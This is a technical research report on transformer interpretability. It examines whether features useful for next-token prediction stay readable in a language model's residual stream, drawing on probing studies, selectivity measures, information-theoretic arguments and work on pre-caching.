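# Do features that help predict the next token survive deeper into a language model's residual stream?

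## How a transformer carries information to its output

A large language model is a neural network that reads a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Almost all such models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers. At every layer, the model computes a long list of numbers for each token. Researchers can often use these numbers to identify properties of the text, called features, such as whether a verb is in the past tense or a noun is plural. Some features remain readable at the last layer, while others fade along the way. One hypothesis is that the features that last are the ones that help predict the next token, rather than the ones most plainly marked in the word itself.

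### From token to prediction

Take the text "Yesterday she walked" and follow its last token. The model looks up "walked" in a table, the embedding matrix, and retrieves a vector of several hundred to tens of thousands of numbers. Each layer then changes this vector twice. An attention block gathers information from the vectors at earlier positions ("Yesterday", "she") and adds the result to the vector for "walked". A feed-forward block, a small network that works on one position at a time, computes something from the vector and adds that too. If $h_l$ is the vector after layer $l$, then

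$$h_l = h_{l-1} + a_l + m_l$$

where $a_l$ is what the attention block writes and $m_l$ is what the feed-forward block writes. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. It does no processing of its own; layers communicate by reading from it and adding to it. Starting from the embedding $h_0$ and applying the equation through all $L$ layers gives

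$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (a_l + m_l)$$

so the final state is the embedding plus everything that any layer wrote.

To turn that state into a prediction, the model normalizes it (rescales it to a standard size) and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix $W_U$ that produces one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides by their total, which makes them probabilities:

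$$p(\text{next token}) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_L))$$

Normalization aside, the path from the residual stream to the logits is linear, so each logit is a sum of one contribution from the embedding and one from every block. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the full decomposition. The embedding's contribution can express only which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack", an example from Elhage and colleagues.

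Training adjusts all the matrices to reduce a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the next token is "home" and the model gave it a probability of 0.25, the loss is about 1.39; at 0.5 it is about 0.69. The loss has no term for features such as tense or number, so they matter to training only through their effect on predictions. These include predictions at later positions, because attention blocks there also read the vector for "walked" at layers below the top. No layers remain after $h_L$, so only the unembedding reads it, to predict the next token.

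### Why information persists by default

Suppose an early layer writes a vector $v$ that marks the past tense. Every later state then contains $v$ as one term of its sum, without any layer having to preserve it. A feature can therefore be readable at the last layer simply because nothing removed it. We call this effect carry-through. Showing that a feature survived because it was useful requires ruling out carry-through.

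Layers can still remove information from the stream, most directly by reading a vector $v$ and writing $-v$. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of this in feed-forward neurons whose output weights point almost opposite to their input weights, and in some attention heads (the units that make up an attention block) that attend mainly to their own position and write back roughly the negative of what they read. They suggested that these neurons and heads do "memory management", freeing space in a crowded stream. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a concrete case in a four-layer model, where heads in a later layer consistently erase the output of a head in the first layer.

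The evidence from larger models is coarser. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, compared the direction of each layer's write with the direction of the residual stream in Llama 3.1 70B, mostly on ten mathematics problems. A write that points against the stream suggests erasure, and one that points along it suggests reinforcement. Some early layers mostly reinforced the stream, but the rest of the first half tended to erase. From around the middle onward, layers strengthened what the stream already held. The measure gives only one number per layer, so it may show neither effect when a layer deletes one feature while amplifying another. Still, the results suggest that models delete a good deal, much of it in the first half of their layers.

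Later layers can also drown out a component by writing unrelated information along the same direction. Far more neurons write to the stream than it has dimensions. By Elhage and colleagues' count, the layers before layer 25 of a 50-layer model have about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Features therefore have to share directions, and anything else written along $v$ adds noise that makes the tense harder to read.

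A layer may also rotate a feature, cancelling $v$ and writing the same information along a different direction. The information survives, but a probe fitted to the old direction no longer detects it. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, trained a separate linear map at each layer of eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models to recover the final prediction, and found that the part of the stream these maps rely on shifts with depth. Because of such shifts, researchers usually fit a new probe for every layer.

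Normalization adds a slower kind of loss, in which a component stays the same size but its influence shrinks as the stream grows. Most current models normalize a copy of the stream before each block reads it, and normalize the final state before the unembedding. A component's effect at each of these points therefore depends on its share of the stream's total length (its norm). Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, explain that the norm tends to grow because even a write at right angles to the stream lengthens it, and in a space with thousands of dimensions the writes are unlikely to point backwards consistently enough to offset this.

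Suppose the tense component has length 3 in a residual stream of length 5, a share of 0.6, and each later layer adds a vector of length 5 at right angles to everything already in the stream. By Pythagoras, the stream's squared length grows by 25 per layer, so its length is 10 after 3 layers and 30 after 35. The tense component still has length 3, but its share falls to 0.3 and then 0.1. After 35 layers and normalization, the tense signal reaching the unembedding is therefore one sixth as strong as it would have been at the start.

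A smaller share does not necessarily make the feature harder to decode. If nothing else writes along the tense direction, a reader can multiply by six and recover the signal exactly. The shrinkage does matter for the logits, because the unembedding's weights are fixed, and for any reader whose training penalizes large weights. Norm growth also makes the stream's direction harder to change. As Figliolia and Millidge point out, the same update turns a long stream much less than a short one, and weight decay, the usual training penalty on large weights, discourages late layers from compensating with bigger writes. In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues measured a sharp drop in the relative size of the writes near the middle of the network. The writes grew again in the last few layers, which lets those layers change the stream more just before the output.

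Some recent models don't use a plain sum. The design in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) divides the stream by the square root of the number of blocks that have written to it. This limits the norm's growth, but old components still shrink as in the example above. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a wider pathway of several parallel streams with learned mixing between them. In *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the four streams of the DeepSeek-V4-Flash model and found most of the mixing in the first half of its 43 layers. Switching off the mixing in layers 22 to 42 raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by only 1.9%, compared with 41% for the earlier layers. So in the second half, each stream mostly carries its contents forward as a single stream would.

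The Kimi team's "attention residuals" are a bigger change. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), the team calls each layer's shrinking share of the sum "dilution" and replaces the sum with a learned weighting of earlier outputs. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) explains that each block can then select which earlier outputs to read instead of receiving all of them equally. An early write no longer persists automatically in such a model, and it could vanish from one layer's input and return at full strength in the next. Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3, like most of the models that researchers have probed, keep the plain sum.

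### Probes, control tasks and selectivity

Researchers test whether a state contains a feature by training a probe, a small classifier or regression that predicts the feature from the state. For tense, they would run the model over many sentences, save the residual stream at each verb, label the verbs as past or present, fit the probe on some of them and score it on the rest. Repeating this at every layer shows how well a probe can predict the feature at each depth.

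A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the stream's numbers for each label, so it succeeds only if a nearly flat boundary separates the labels. A non-linear probe, usually a small multi-layer perceptron (MLP), adds one or more layers of neurons between the stream and the labels and can detect more complex encodings. This extra power makes its successes harder to interpret, because a property may be computable from a state without the state encoding it in any meaningful sense (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

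Even a simple probe can score well by memorizing words. If the state identifies the token as "walked", the probe can learn from its training examples that "walked" is a past tense. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. The labels have no linguistic content, so a probe can predict them only by identifying the word and memorizing its label. Their measure, selectivity, is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task.

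Hewitt and Liang tried it on part-of-speech tagging with ELMo, an earlier language model that used recurrent networks instead of a transformer. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. An MLP probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the MLP could have learned nearly any labelling of the words, so its high score is weak evidence about ELMo.

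Hewitt and Liang found that from ELMo's first layer to its second, the linear probe's accuracy fell from 97.2% to 96.6%, but its selectivity rose from 26.0 to 31.4 because accuracy on the control task fell further, from 71.2% to 65.2%. They attribute this to word identity being easier to read from the first layer. Selectivity can therefore rise with depth simply because word identity is fading, even if the feature itself is no better represented. The same problem affects retention, the share of a feature's best selectivity that remains at the last layer.

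*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a related objection, that success on a control task may not be due to the probe alone. Its method, which probes a model through a learned prompt, scored 74.48% on randomly assigned tags. That score would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests pointed the opposite way. The objection seems right, because when the word determines the label, any state that identifies the word already contains the information needed for the control task.

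Probes can also exploit shortcuts other than words, and each shortcut needs a matching control. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether a state taken from a model's written-out reasoning will work when patched into another run. States from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control gives every position a fixed random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. Against the shuffled labels, all 50 probes at the layers of main interest still had positive selectivity.

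None of this shows that the model uses the information the probe finds. Barez and colleagues note that a state can hold "leftover" information from earlier processing that no later computation uses. We should expect leftovers in a transformer, because its layers add to the residual stream rather than overwrite it.

### The logit lens

The logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, needs no labels. It applies the unembedding to the state at an intermediate layer to show which tokens the model would favour if it stopped there. However, intermediate layers need not store information in the form that the unembedding reads, and the unembedding amplifies some directions (its leading singular directions) far more than others. Lombardo and colleagues found that the logit lens revealed almost nothing until the late layers of two 32-billion-parameter models. Their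 trained maps, by contrast, ranked the model's eventual choice first about 20% of the time from layer 1, out of a vocabulary of roughly 100,000 tokens. A feature or token that the logit lens misses may therefore still be readable by other means.

### Middle layers often beat the last

Information is usually easier to read from an intermediate layer than from the last one, even though the last layer builds on all the others. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) used the states at every layer of several models, including Pythia, Llama 3, BERT and the non-transformer Mamba, as text embeddings in 32 classification, clustering and reranking tasks. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average gain ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle.

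In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (2025), predictions from internal layers fitted people's reading times better than those from the last layer, although later layers better fitted some other measures, such as the N400 brain response.

Skean and colleagues suspect that the training objective explains why language models' middle layers work better as embeddings than their last. Four image models that do not predict the next piece of their input kept improving up to the last layer, whereas AIM, which predicts the next patch of an image, peaked in the middle as language models do. BERT fits this explanation less well, because it is trained to fill in masked words instead of continuing a text, yet one of its earlier layers still did better than its last. In Pythia, the states are most compressed in the middle layers, around where they work best as embeddings, so the last layer's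 weaker performance is not simply a result of holding less information.

They suggest that the last layer can become too specialized in the model's training task. Since a language model is trained to predict the next token, this specialization should preserve features that help with that prediction and weaken the rest. Average scores over 32 tasks do not show which features a model kept.

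## What the hypothesis claims and how it can be tested

Testing the hypothesis takes three measurements for each feature: how much of it a probe can still read at the last layer (retention), how much it helps to predict the next token (usefulness), and how plainly the word itself marks it (salience). The hypothesis is that, among features of equal salience, the more useful ones have higher retention. No known paper measures all three together, so the definitions below are specific to this report, though each builds on a measure researchers already use.

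### Retention

Retention starts from selectivity, which Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, computed at every layer of 25 language models, using random word labels as the control. If $\mathrm{Sel}_l(f)$ is the selectivity of feature $f$ at layer $l$, and layer 0 is the input embedding, then retention is

$$R(f) = \frac{\mathrm{Sel}_L(f)}{\max_{0 \le l \le L} \mathrm{Sel}_l(f)}$$

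A feature whose selectivity peaks at 0.50 and ends at 0.40 has a retention of 0.8. Dividing by the peak compares each feature with its own best layer, which helps because some features are harder to probe than others. When the peak is close to zero, retention would be mostly noise, and plain accuracy is the better guide. This applies to lexemes (a word's dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked"), whose selectivity stayed near zero at every depth in Li and Subramani's results.

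Some features are ratings instead of classes, such as how concrete a word's meaning is. Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, fitted linear regressions to human ratings of words, then repeated the fit with the ratings shuffled among the words. Selectivity here is the $R^2$ for the true ratings (the share of their variance that the probe explains) minus the $R^2$ for the shuffled ones. The shuffled scores ran from −0.58 to −0.01, because a probe fitted to noise predicts the ratings of new words worse than the average rating does. Subtracting these negative scores can make selectivity higher than the raw $R^2$, so retention is safer to compare among rated features, or among classified ones, than across the two.

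### Usefulness

The simplest version, raw usefulness, is the mutual information between the feature $F$ and the next token, $I(F; X_{t+1})$. This is the average number of bits by which knowing the feature reduces uncertainty about that token.

Take an invented example in which the next token is always "is" or "are". Half of all subjects are singular, and the verb matches the subject's number 90% of the time. Someone who doesn't know the number faces a coin flip, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Someone who knows it faces

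$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits}$$

so subject number carries 0.53 bits about the verb. Now suppose that the subject's colour leaves the verb at 50/50. The uncertainty is still 1 bit, and colour carries none.

The current token often already supplies the information that a feature would. After "The dogs", the word "dogs" shows that the subject is plural, so a separate record of its number adds nothing. After "The dogs near the tree", the word "tree" doesn't show whether the subject is plural, so all 0.53 bits must come from earlier in the sentence. Added usefulness, $I(F; X_{t+1} \mid X_t)$, measures what the feature contributes to the prediction once the current token is known. It suits features that depend on context, but it is zero by definition for any feature that the current token fully determines, however much that feature matters to the prediction.

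Added usefulness can also be larger than raw usefulness. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a small transformer on a stream of bits in which every third bit is 1 if the two random bits before it differ and 0 if they match. Suppose the model has just processed the second random bit and the position in the cycle is known. The first bit alone does not help predict the third, so its raw usefulness is zero. Combined with the second bit, it determines the third, so its added usefulness is one bit.

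The third version, removal cost, is how much removing the feature raises a model's loss. It measures what a particular model gains from the feature, rather than what an ideal predictor could gain, which is what mutual information measures. *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?* (2021) took this approach with models trained on English Wikipedia, deleting or scrambling parts of a long context and measuring the effect on prediction. Deleting function words or shuffling words within small windows had very little effect.

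Removing a feature from the model's state, rather than from the text, can make the test circular. If an experimenter erases features at the last layer, erasing one that has already faded will not increase the loss. The measured increase would then be larger for better-retained features by construction. Erasing the feature from the text or from an early layer avoids this problem, provided that the experimenter measures the loss only at the next token, since the model also uses early states to predict later tokens.

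### Salience and the claim itself

Salience is selectivity at the input embedding, $S(f) = \mathrm{Sel}_0(f)$. A token's embedding is the same wherever the token appears, so a probe can read from it only what the token itself shows. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise uses the input embedding matrix as its reference for a word's surface form. The grammatical number of "dogs" is salient at "dogs" but not at "tree". Salience also depends on how the model splits words. Li and Subramani probed the last piece of a split word, and the embedding of a piece like "ed" may show the tense but not the verb.

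In its simplest form, the claim is about a regression across features:

$$R(f) = \alpha + \beta\, U(f) + \gamma\, S(f) + \varepsilon$$

where $U$ is any of the three versions of usefulness and $\varepsilon$ is whatever the other terms leave unexplained. The hypothesis predicts that $\beta$ is positive. If plain marking in the word is what makes a feature last, $\gamma$ should be positive and $\beta$ near zero. If carry-through explains everything, features should persist regardless of either, and both coefficients should be small. Mixtures are possible, and the true relation need not be a straight line.

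There are two reasons to hold salience fixed. First, useful features such as number and tense are often plainly marked, so a simple correlation between usefulness and retention could come from salience. Second, the definition of retention itself tends to give plainly marked features lower scores. A feature with a selectivity of 0.8 at the embedding and 0.4 at the last layer cannot have a retention above 0.5, whereas one that rises from 0.1 to 0.4 can have a retention of 1.

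Each feature is only one data point, so a fair test needs many features. Li and Subramani compared two properties, lexeme and inflection (grammatical forms such as past tense or plural), which differ in more than their usefulness for prediction. As they point out, there are far more lexemes than inflections to choose between, and rare words cause many of the errors, so part of the gap between the two properties could exist because lexemes are harder to identify. Tikhomirova and Wulff probed 58 features in ten models, which is enough for a regression, but did not measure how much each feature helps with prediction.

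### Earlier statements of the idea

The earliest known statement close to this hypothesis is in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, by Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019). They drew on the information bottleneck, a principle that Naftali Tishby and colleagues proposed in 1999, under which the best summary of an input keeps only what is informative about some output. Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky applied it to the layers of deep networks in 2015. Voita and colleagues applied it to the states of single tokens in a transformer, where the choice of output, which is the next token for a language model, determines which features to keep and which to drop. They did not contrast how useful a feature is with how plainly a word marks it.

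Li and Subramani came closer to drawing that contrast. They suggested that models keep inflectional features because these "constrain surface realization", meaning the word forms that can appear, and that models move away from the token's identity. This was one reading of their results, and they did not measure how much inflection constrains the next word.

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) discusses a stronger version of the hypothesis, that a state contains only what is relevant to the next token. The paper says one might reasonably expect this, but examines why it fails and traces many of the extra features to training signals from other positions.

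### The argument from the last layer

The case for the hypothesis depends on which parts of the model use each state. According to Voita and colleagues, a token's state in a language model both predicts the next token and preserves information that later positions need to build their own states. Only the unembedding uses the last layer's state, so that state serves only to predict the next token, and changing it can alter only the prediction at its own position.

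In "The dogs near the tree are", the token after the second "the" will almost certainly be a noun or an adjective, and the grammatical number of "dogs" does little to help predict it. A verb may follow "tree", and the number strongly affects whether that verb is singular or plural. If the hypothesis is right, a probe at the last layer should recover the subject's number well at "tree" and less well at the second "the", even if the middle layers encode it at both. Comparing one feature across positions would also avoid the problem that some features are harder to probe than others.

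Voita and colleagues tested the broader prediction that the training objective determines what information the top layers hold. They trained three six-layer transformers on the same data: a language model, a masked language model that fills in hidden words, and a translation model. They then grouped the states at each layer into 10,000 clusters and estimated how much a state's cluster revealed about the input token.

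In the language model, information about the input token fell with depth while information about the next token rose. In the translation model, whose top layer passes information about the source words to a separate decoder, it fell much more slowly. In the masked model, information about the token fell at first and then recovered in the top two layers, just before the model has to predict that token. All three models have residual connections, so those connections alone cannot explain the differences. The result supports the idea that the training objective shapes the last layer, although the models were small and this comparison covered only token identity.

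Shai and colleagues studied a more controlled case, using data they generated from small random processes with hidden states. For these processes, they could calculate the ideal belief at every point (the probability of each hidden state, given the tokens so far). In one process, called Mess3, differences between beliefs show up in the next-token probabilities, and a linear regression recovered the beliefs from the last layer of a transformer trained on it. The bit stream described above has 36 possible beliefs, many of which give the same next-token probabilities and differ only about later tokens. For this process, the regression failed on the last layer but succeeded on the combined states from all layers. The model had computed these distinctions, but they were no longer linearly readable at the last layer, where they had no effect on the next-token prediction.

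*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that, in an eight-layer model trained on web text, the last layer's states were more informative than any other layer's about the model's decisions for both the next token and the token after it. The second result would be surprising if the last layer served only the next token. But in natural text, unlike in the bit stream, much of what helps predict one word, such as the topic, also helps predict the following word. The study also defined each decision by a summary of last-layer states, which may have favoured the last layer in the comparison.

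### The gap in the argument

The argument shows that a model doesn't need to keep a feature that is useless for predicting the next token, but not that anything removes the feature.

Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, sets out the distinction. A state $S_t$ is predictively sufficient if it gives the same next-token probabilities as the full text so far:

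$$P(X_{t+1} \mid X_{1:t}) = P(X_{t+1} \mid S_t)$$

Suppose someone picks one of two biased coins at random and tosses it repeatedly. One lands on A 80% of the time and the other 20%. To predict the next toss, you only need to know how many more As than Bs have appeared. The sequences AAB, ABA and BAA all give A a 68% chance, so a sufficient state can discard their order. But a state that kept the order would make the same prediction and have the same loss.

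The same point follows from a formula that Chedid gives for excess loss, the amount by which a model's expected loss exceeds that of a perfect predictor. Let $p^*$ be the true next-token probabilities, $p^S$ the best prediction anyone could make from the state, and $\hat p$ the model's actual prediction. Then

$$\text{excess loss} = D(p^*, p^S) + D(p^S, \hat p)$$

where $D(p, q)$ is the extra loss from predicting with $q$ when $p$ is true (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), averaged over texts. The first term on the right is the predictive information missing from the state. The second is the error of the prediction head, which in a language model is the final normalization and unembedding.

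In the "is" and "are" example, suppose the last state were identical for singular and plural subjects. The best possible head could then only guess 50/50, and the first term would be 0.53 bits, or 0.37 in the natural-log units of the training loss. If the head guessed 60/40 instead, the second term would add another 0.02. Useful information is therefore expensive to lose. But neither term grows when the state holds something extra, such as the subject's colour, as long as the head ignores it. The information bottleneck does penalize extras. Its objective is to minimize

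$$I(S_t; X_{1:t}) - \beta\, I(S_t; X_{t+1})$$

where $\beta$ here sets how much prediction counts against compression, and the first term charges for everything the state retains about the text. Ordinary language-model training has no such term.

Any pressure to discard information must therefore be indirect. It could come, for example, from crowding in the residual stream, or from useless information that reaches the logits and distorts them. *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) found signs of such pressure. During the training of OLMo2 7B, the model's states first gained information about the text to be predicted, then lost information about the input, approaching a bound at which all the information they retain is predictive. Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters struggled to compress in this way late in training.

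The measurement is coarse, though, because it softly assigns the direction of each state to random reference points and averages over all layers. Most of the results also use only one token of context at a time. They suggest that training compresses the states, but they don't show which features disappear or whether this happens at the last layer.

*What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that compression goes very far. Training may not reach the ideal bottleneck, and residual connections tend to counteract compression. A general-purpose model also has no single target that determines what is irrelevant, because the next request could be about anything.

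In one study, researchers showed three vision-language models images and asked questions with one-word answers, such as whether an image contained a blue sphere. The researchers could predict the sphere's size and material from the model's highest final logits, though the question mentioned neither. Logits are computed from the last residual-stream state, so that state must have contained information about both properties. This counts against the strong claim that only useful features survive, but it is compatible with the weaker claim that useful features survive better.

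### Fading means harder to read

"Losing" a feature could mean that the information is gone or that a probe can no longer recover it. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) rules out the first meaning for almost all standard models. It proves that, with probability one, two different prompts never produce exactly the same last-layer state at their final token. The theorem covers decoder-only transformers, the usual design for language models, that are built from smooth functions, started from random weights and trained for a finite number of gradient steps.

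The proof treats the distance between two prompts' states as a function of the model's weights. This function is smooth enough that it equals zero either for all weights or only on a set of measure zero. The proof rules out the first case by showing how to construct weights that give the two prompts different states. Random initialization almost surely misses the measure-zero set, and gradient steps cannot move a spread-out range of starting weights into it. An engineer can still create exceptions deliberately, for instance by giving two tokens identical embeddings.

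Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions among the states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in models including GPT-2, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 8B, and found none. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.62 apart at the last. Their algorithm, SIPIT, recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from GPT-2 Small without error. It works from left to right, running the model on candidate tokens until one reproduces the observed state, and it needs the states at every position. Recovering a prompt from the final state alone is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method to future work.

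*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) notes that transformers are not invertible in the strict mathematical sense, because normalization, attention and other components can map different vectors to the same output. They become invertible when the inputs are restricted to sequences of real tokens, as they are in the theorem.

If the last state identifies the whole prompt, it contains every feature that the prompt determines, including the order of the coin tosses and the number of every noun. "Fading" must then mean that a feature becomes harder to read with a given kind of probe. The drop in information that Voita and colleagues measured fits this interpretation. Their estimate used only the cluster that each state fell into, so it would fall when states stopped grouping by token, even if every state remained unique.

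Injectivity also changes the argument from the last layer, because a state that identifies the full text is automatically sufficient. The first term in the formula for excess loss is therefore zero, and all the excess comes from the head. Training rewards putting useful information in a form that the unembedding can use. Since the unembedding is linear, a linear probe is a reasonable tool for the last layer, although it can also find directions that have little effect on the unembedding's output.

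Chedid points out that a later layer, taken over all positions together, cannot contain more information about the next token than an earlier one, because the model computes each layer from the one before. Layers can still move that information to the position where it is needed and make it easier to use.

### Where to place the probe

Retention measures how well a probe can read a feature, so it depends on which vectors the probe is given. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) ran over 54,000 probing evaluations on nine Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models, using 24 text-classification tasks in 31 languages. They probed eight places in each layer, including the residual stream, the attention output and the normalized copies of the stream that the attention and feed-forward blocks take as input.

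The residual stream was not the best place to probe at any layer of any model. Probing it 60% of the way through the network instead of at the last layer raised accuracy by only about half a percentage point on average. Probing the copy that the feed-forward block reads at that depth raised it by 2.4 points. This copy differs from the layer's final output only in being normalized and lacking what the feed-forward block adds. Normalization removes little besides the vector's length, so much of the advantage probably comes from the information being easier to read rather than from extra information.

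These probes classified whole texts from states averaged over all tokens, so the figures may not hold for single words. They do show that the choice of module can matter more than a large change in depth. So if one study probes the raw stream and another a normalized copy, a difference in retention between them is weak evidence about the features.

The text around a word also affects the results. Tikhomirova and Wulff extracted each word's states in three ways: from the word alone, from a fixed question about its meaning, and as an average over 50 natural sentences. Adding context raised median selectivity by 0.112 and flattened the curve across layers, so that selectivity stayed at 80–90% of its peak through much of the network. Words alone gave later and more variable peaks. The 50-sentence average has a drawback for testing the hypothesis, because it blends states from which the model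 was predicting different next tokens.

No feature in any of their models reached its highest selectivity at the last layer. Every retention score would therefore be below 1, so a decline in one feature is not by itself evidence that the model discards information that doesn't help predict the next token. Testing the hypothesis requires comparing retention across features, measured on the same states with the same kind of probe.

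## Why models hold features the next token does not need

Training never directly rewards the last layer for holding a feature that does not help predict the next token, but models hold such features anyway. For example, Fedzechkina and colleagues recovered sphere sizes from final logits. Rofin and colleagues asked which parts of the training signal create these features. Their work is about how features form, but it also bears on how deep into the model they survive, because the parts of the training signal that create a feature differ from layer to layer.

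A feature here is a direction in the residual stream at one layer and position. It is useless for next-token prediction if some optimal predictor could do without it. This definition is all-or-nothing, and whether a feature meets it depends on the position. In "The dogs near the tree are", the number of "dogs" matters for predicting the token after "tree" but hardly matters for predicting the token after the second "the". In natural text, almost any feature shifts the odds of the next token a little, so few features are strictly useless. The definition works best where fixed rules determine what can come next, as in a board game.

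### Three sources of training signal

Training uses the gradient of the loss to determine which direction to move each weight. Rofin and colleagues pick one state, at position $i$ and layer $k$, and split the gradient into three parts by the route each part takes through the model.

The direct part comes from predicting the next token and passes back through the chosen state. The pre-cached part also passes back through that state, but it comes from predictions at later positions, which attend to the state. The shared part does not pass through the state, but it still affects what the state contains because a transformer uses the same weights at every position.

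In "The dogs near the tree are", knowing that "dogs" is plural does little to help the model predict the next token, "near". But it helps the model predict "are" after "tree", where an attention head can fetch the number from "dogs". Training to reduce the loss at "tree" therefore teaches the model to compute the number at "dogs", which is called pre-caching. The weights that fetch the subject's number at "tree" also run at the second "the", and may write the number there too, where it has little use. Rofin and colleagues call this circuit sharing.

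To separate the parts, they compute the gradient twice, once normally and once treating the chosen state as a constant, which blocks any signal through it. If $L_j$ is the loss at position $j$ and $\tilde L_j$ is the same loss with the block in place, then

$$\text{direct} = \nabla L_i - \nabla \tilde L_i$$

$$\text{pre-cached} = \sum_{j>i} \left(\nabla L_j - \nabla \tilde L_j\right)$$

$$\text{shared} = \sum_{j} \nabla \tilde L_j$$

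The three add up exactly to the full gradient.

For a state at the last layer, the pre-cached part is zero because no later attention block reads it. This restates the argument from the last layer in terms of gradients, but that argument has two gaps. The shared part remains, because a last-layer block that writes the subject's number at "tree" has the same weights at "the" and may write the number there too. And a feature that an early layer wrote for later positions stays in the sum unless some layer removes it. A feature that doesn't help predict the next token can therefore reach the last layer in either way. Circuit sharing would also make the comparison between "the" and "tree", suggested earlier as a test of the hypothesis, less clear.

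### How much pre-caching models do

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) introduced the term "pre-caching" for computing features that don't help with the present token but will help with later ones. It contrasts this with a simpler explanation, "breadcrumbs", in which the features that help with the present token happen to be the ones that help later, so the model prepares for later tokens without any training signal to do so. To distinguish the two, the paper uses "myopic" training, which blocks the gradient from each loss to the states at earlier positions. Later positions can still read those states, but training doesn't adjust the states to be useful to them.

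In a task designed to elicit pre-caching, a two-layer transformer receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch at each position. The correct output is $x_n$ when the switch is off and the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten numbers when it is on. The efficient solution is to compute each sine once, when its number arrives, and store it for later positions to use, even though it doesn't help produce the output at its own position.

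Normally trained models did this. With the switch always on, their error was 0.0074, while myopic models had an error of 1.26, no better than always answering zero. With the switch on only 1% of the time, no later position would use about 90% of the sines, yet the normally trained model still computed them.

Pre-caching had a much smaller effect on natural language. A 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model trained normally on short web passages reached a loss of 3.28, compared with 3.40 under myopic training. A version that could not read earlier positions reached 5.33, so most of the value of context came from features that also helped predict the next token at the position where the model computed them. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned existing Pythia checkpoints of 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and pre-caching mattered more in the larger models.

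Rofin and colleagues found a far bigger gap, 2.53 with normal training and 3.29 with myopic training, in tiny four-layer models trained on children's stories. The two teams used different models and data, and they also blocked the gradient in different places. Attention reads earlier positions through keys and values, which are vectors it computes from those positions' states. Wu and colleagues let the weights that compute these vectors learn from later losses, and only stopped the gradient from continuing into the states. Rofin and colleagues blocked it at the keys and values, so those weights could not learn from how later positions used the vectors. This stricter block may explain part of the larger gap.

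If breadcrumbs account for most of what context provides, ordinary text produces relatively few features that are useful only later, and the last layer has less to discard. When features for the next token share a state with features useful only later, the two seem to interfere with each other. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, inserted an extra step after every token. The extra step predicts the next token, while the token's own state serves later positions. Later positions can read the extra steps' states only within a window of 64 tokens.

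At 1.7 billion parameters, this lowered the loss from 2.458 to 2.390. Much of the gain came from the additional computation, since a control with the same extra step but no separation of roles reached 2.410. The separation accounts for the remaining 0.020, and its contribution was nearly the same at all five model sizes, starting from 53 million parameters. Wu and colleagues found a similar difference using another method. They trained a GPT-2 model purely on next tokens while a frozen, normally trained model supplied the earlier states, and the loss fell from 3.28 to 3.26.

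The double role appears to make next-token prediction slightly worse. This is a plausible source of the indirect pressure that the hypothesis requires, because a late layer could improve its prediction by removing content that later positions have already read. Neither experiment tracked individual features to see whether this happens.

### Tracing a feature to its source

Blocking a gradient path shows what a model can learn without it. To find out how much each path contributed to a feature in a normal model, Rofin and colleagues train the model twice. After the first run, a linear probe gives the feature's direction $w$. They then repeat the run from the same starting weights, with the same data in the same order, and compare the feature's value at each step with its value in the finished model:

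$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\langle w, r_{\theta}\rangle - \langle w, r_{\theta^*}\rangle\right)^2$$

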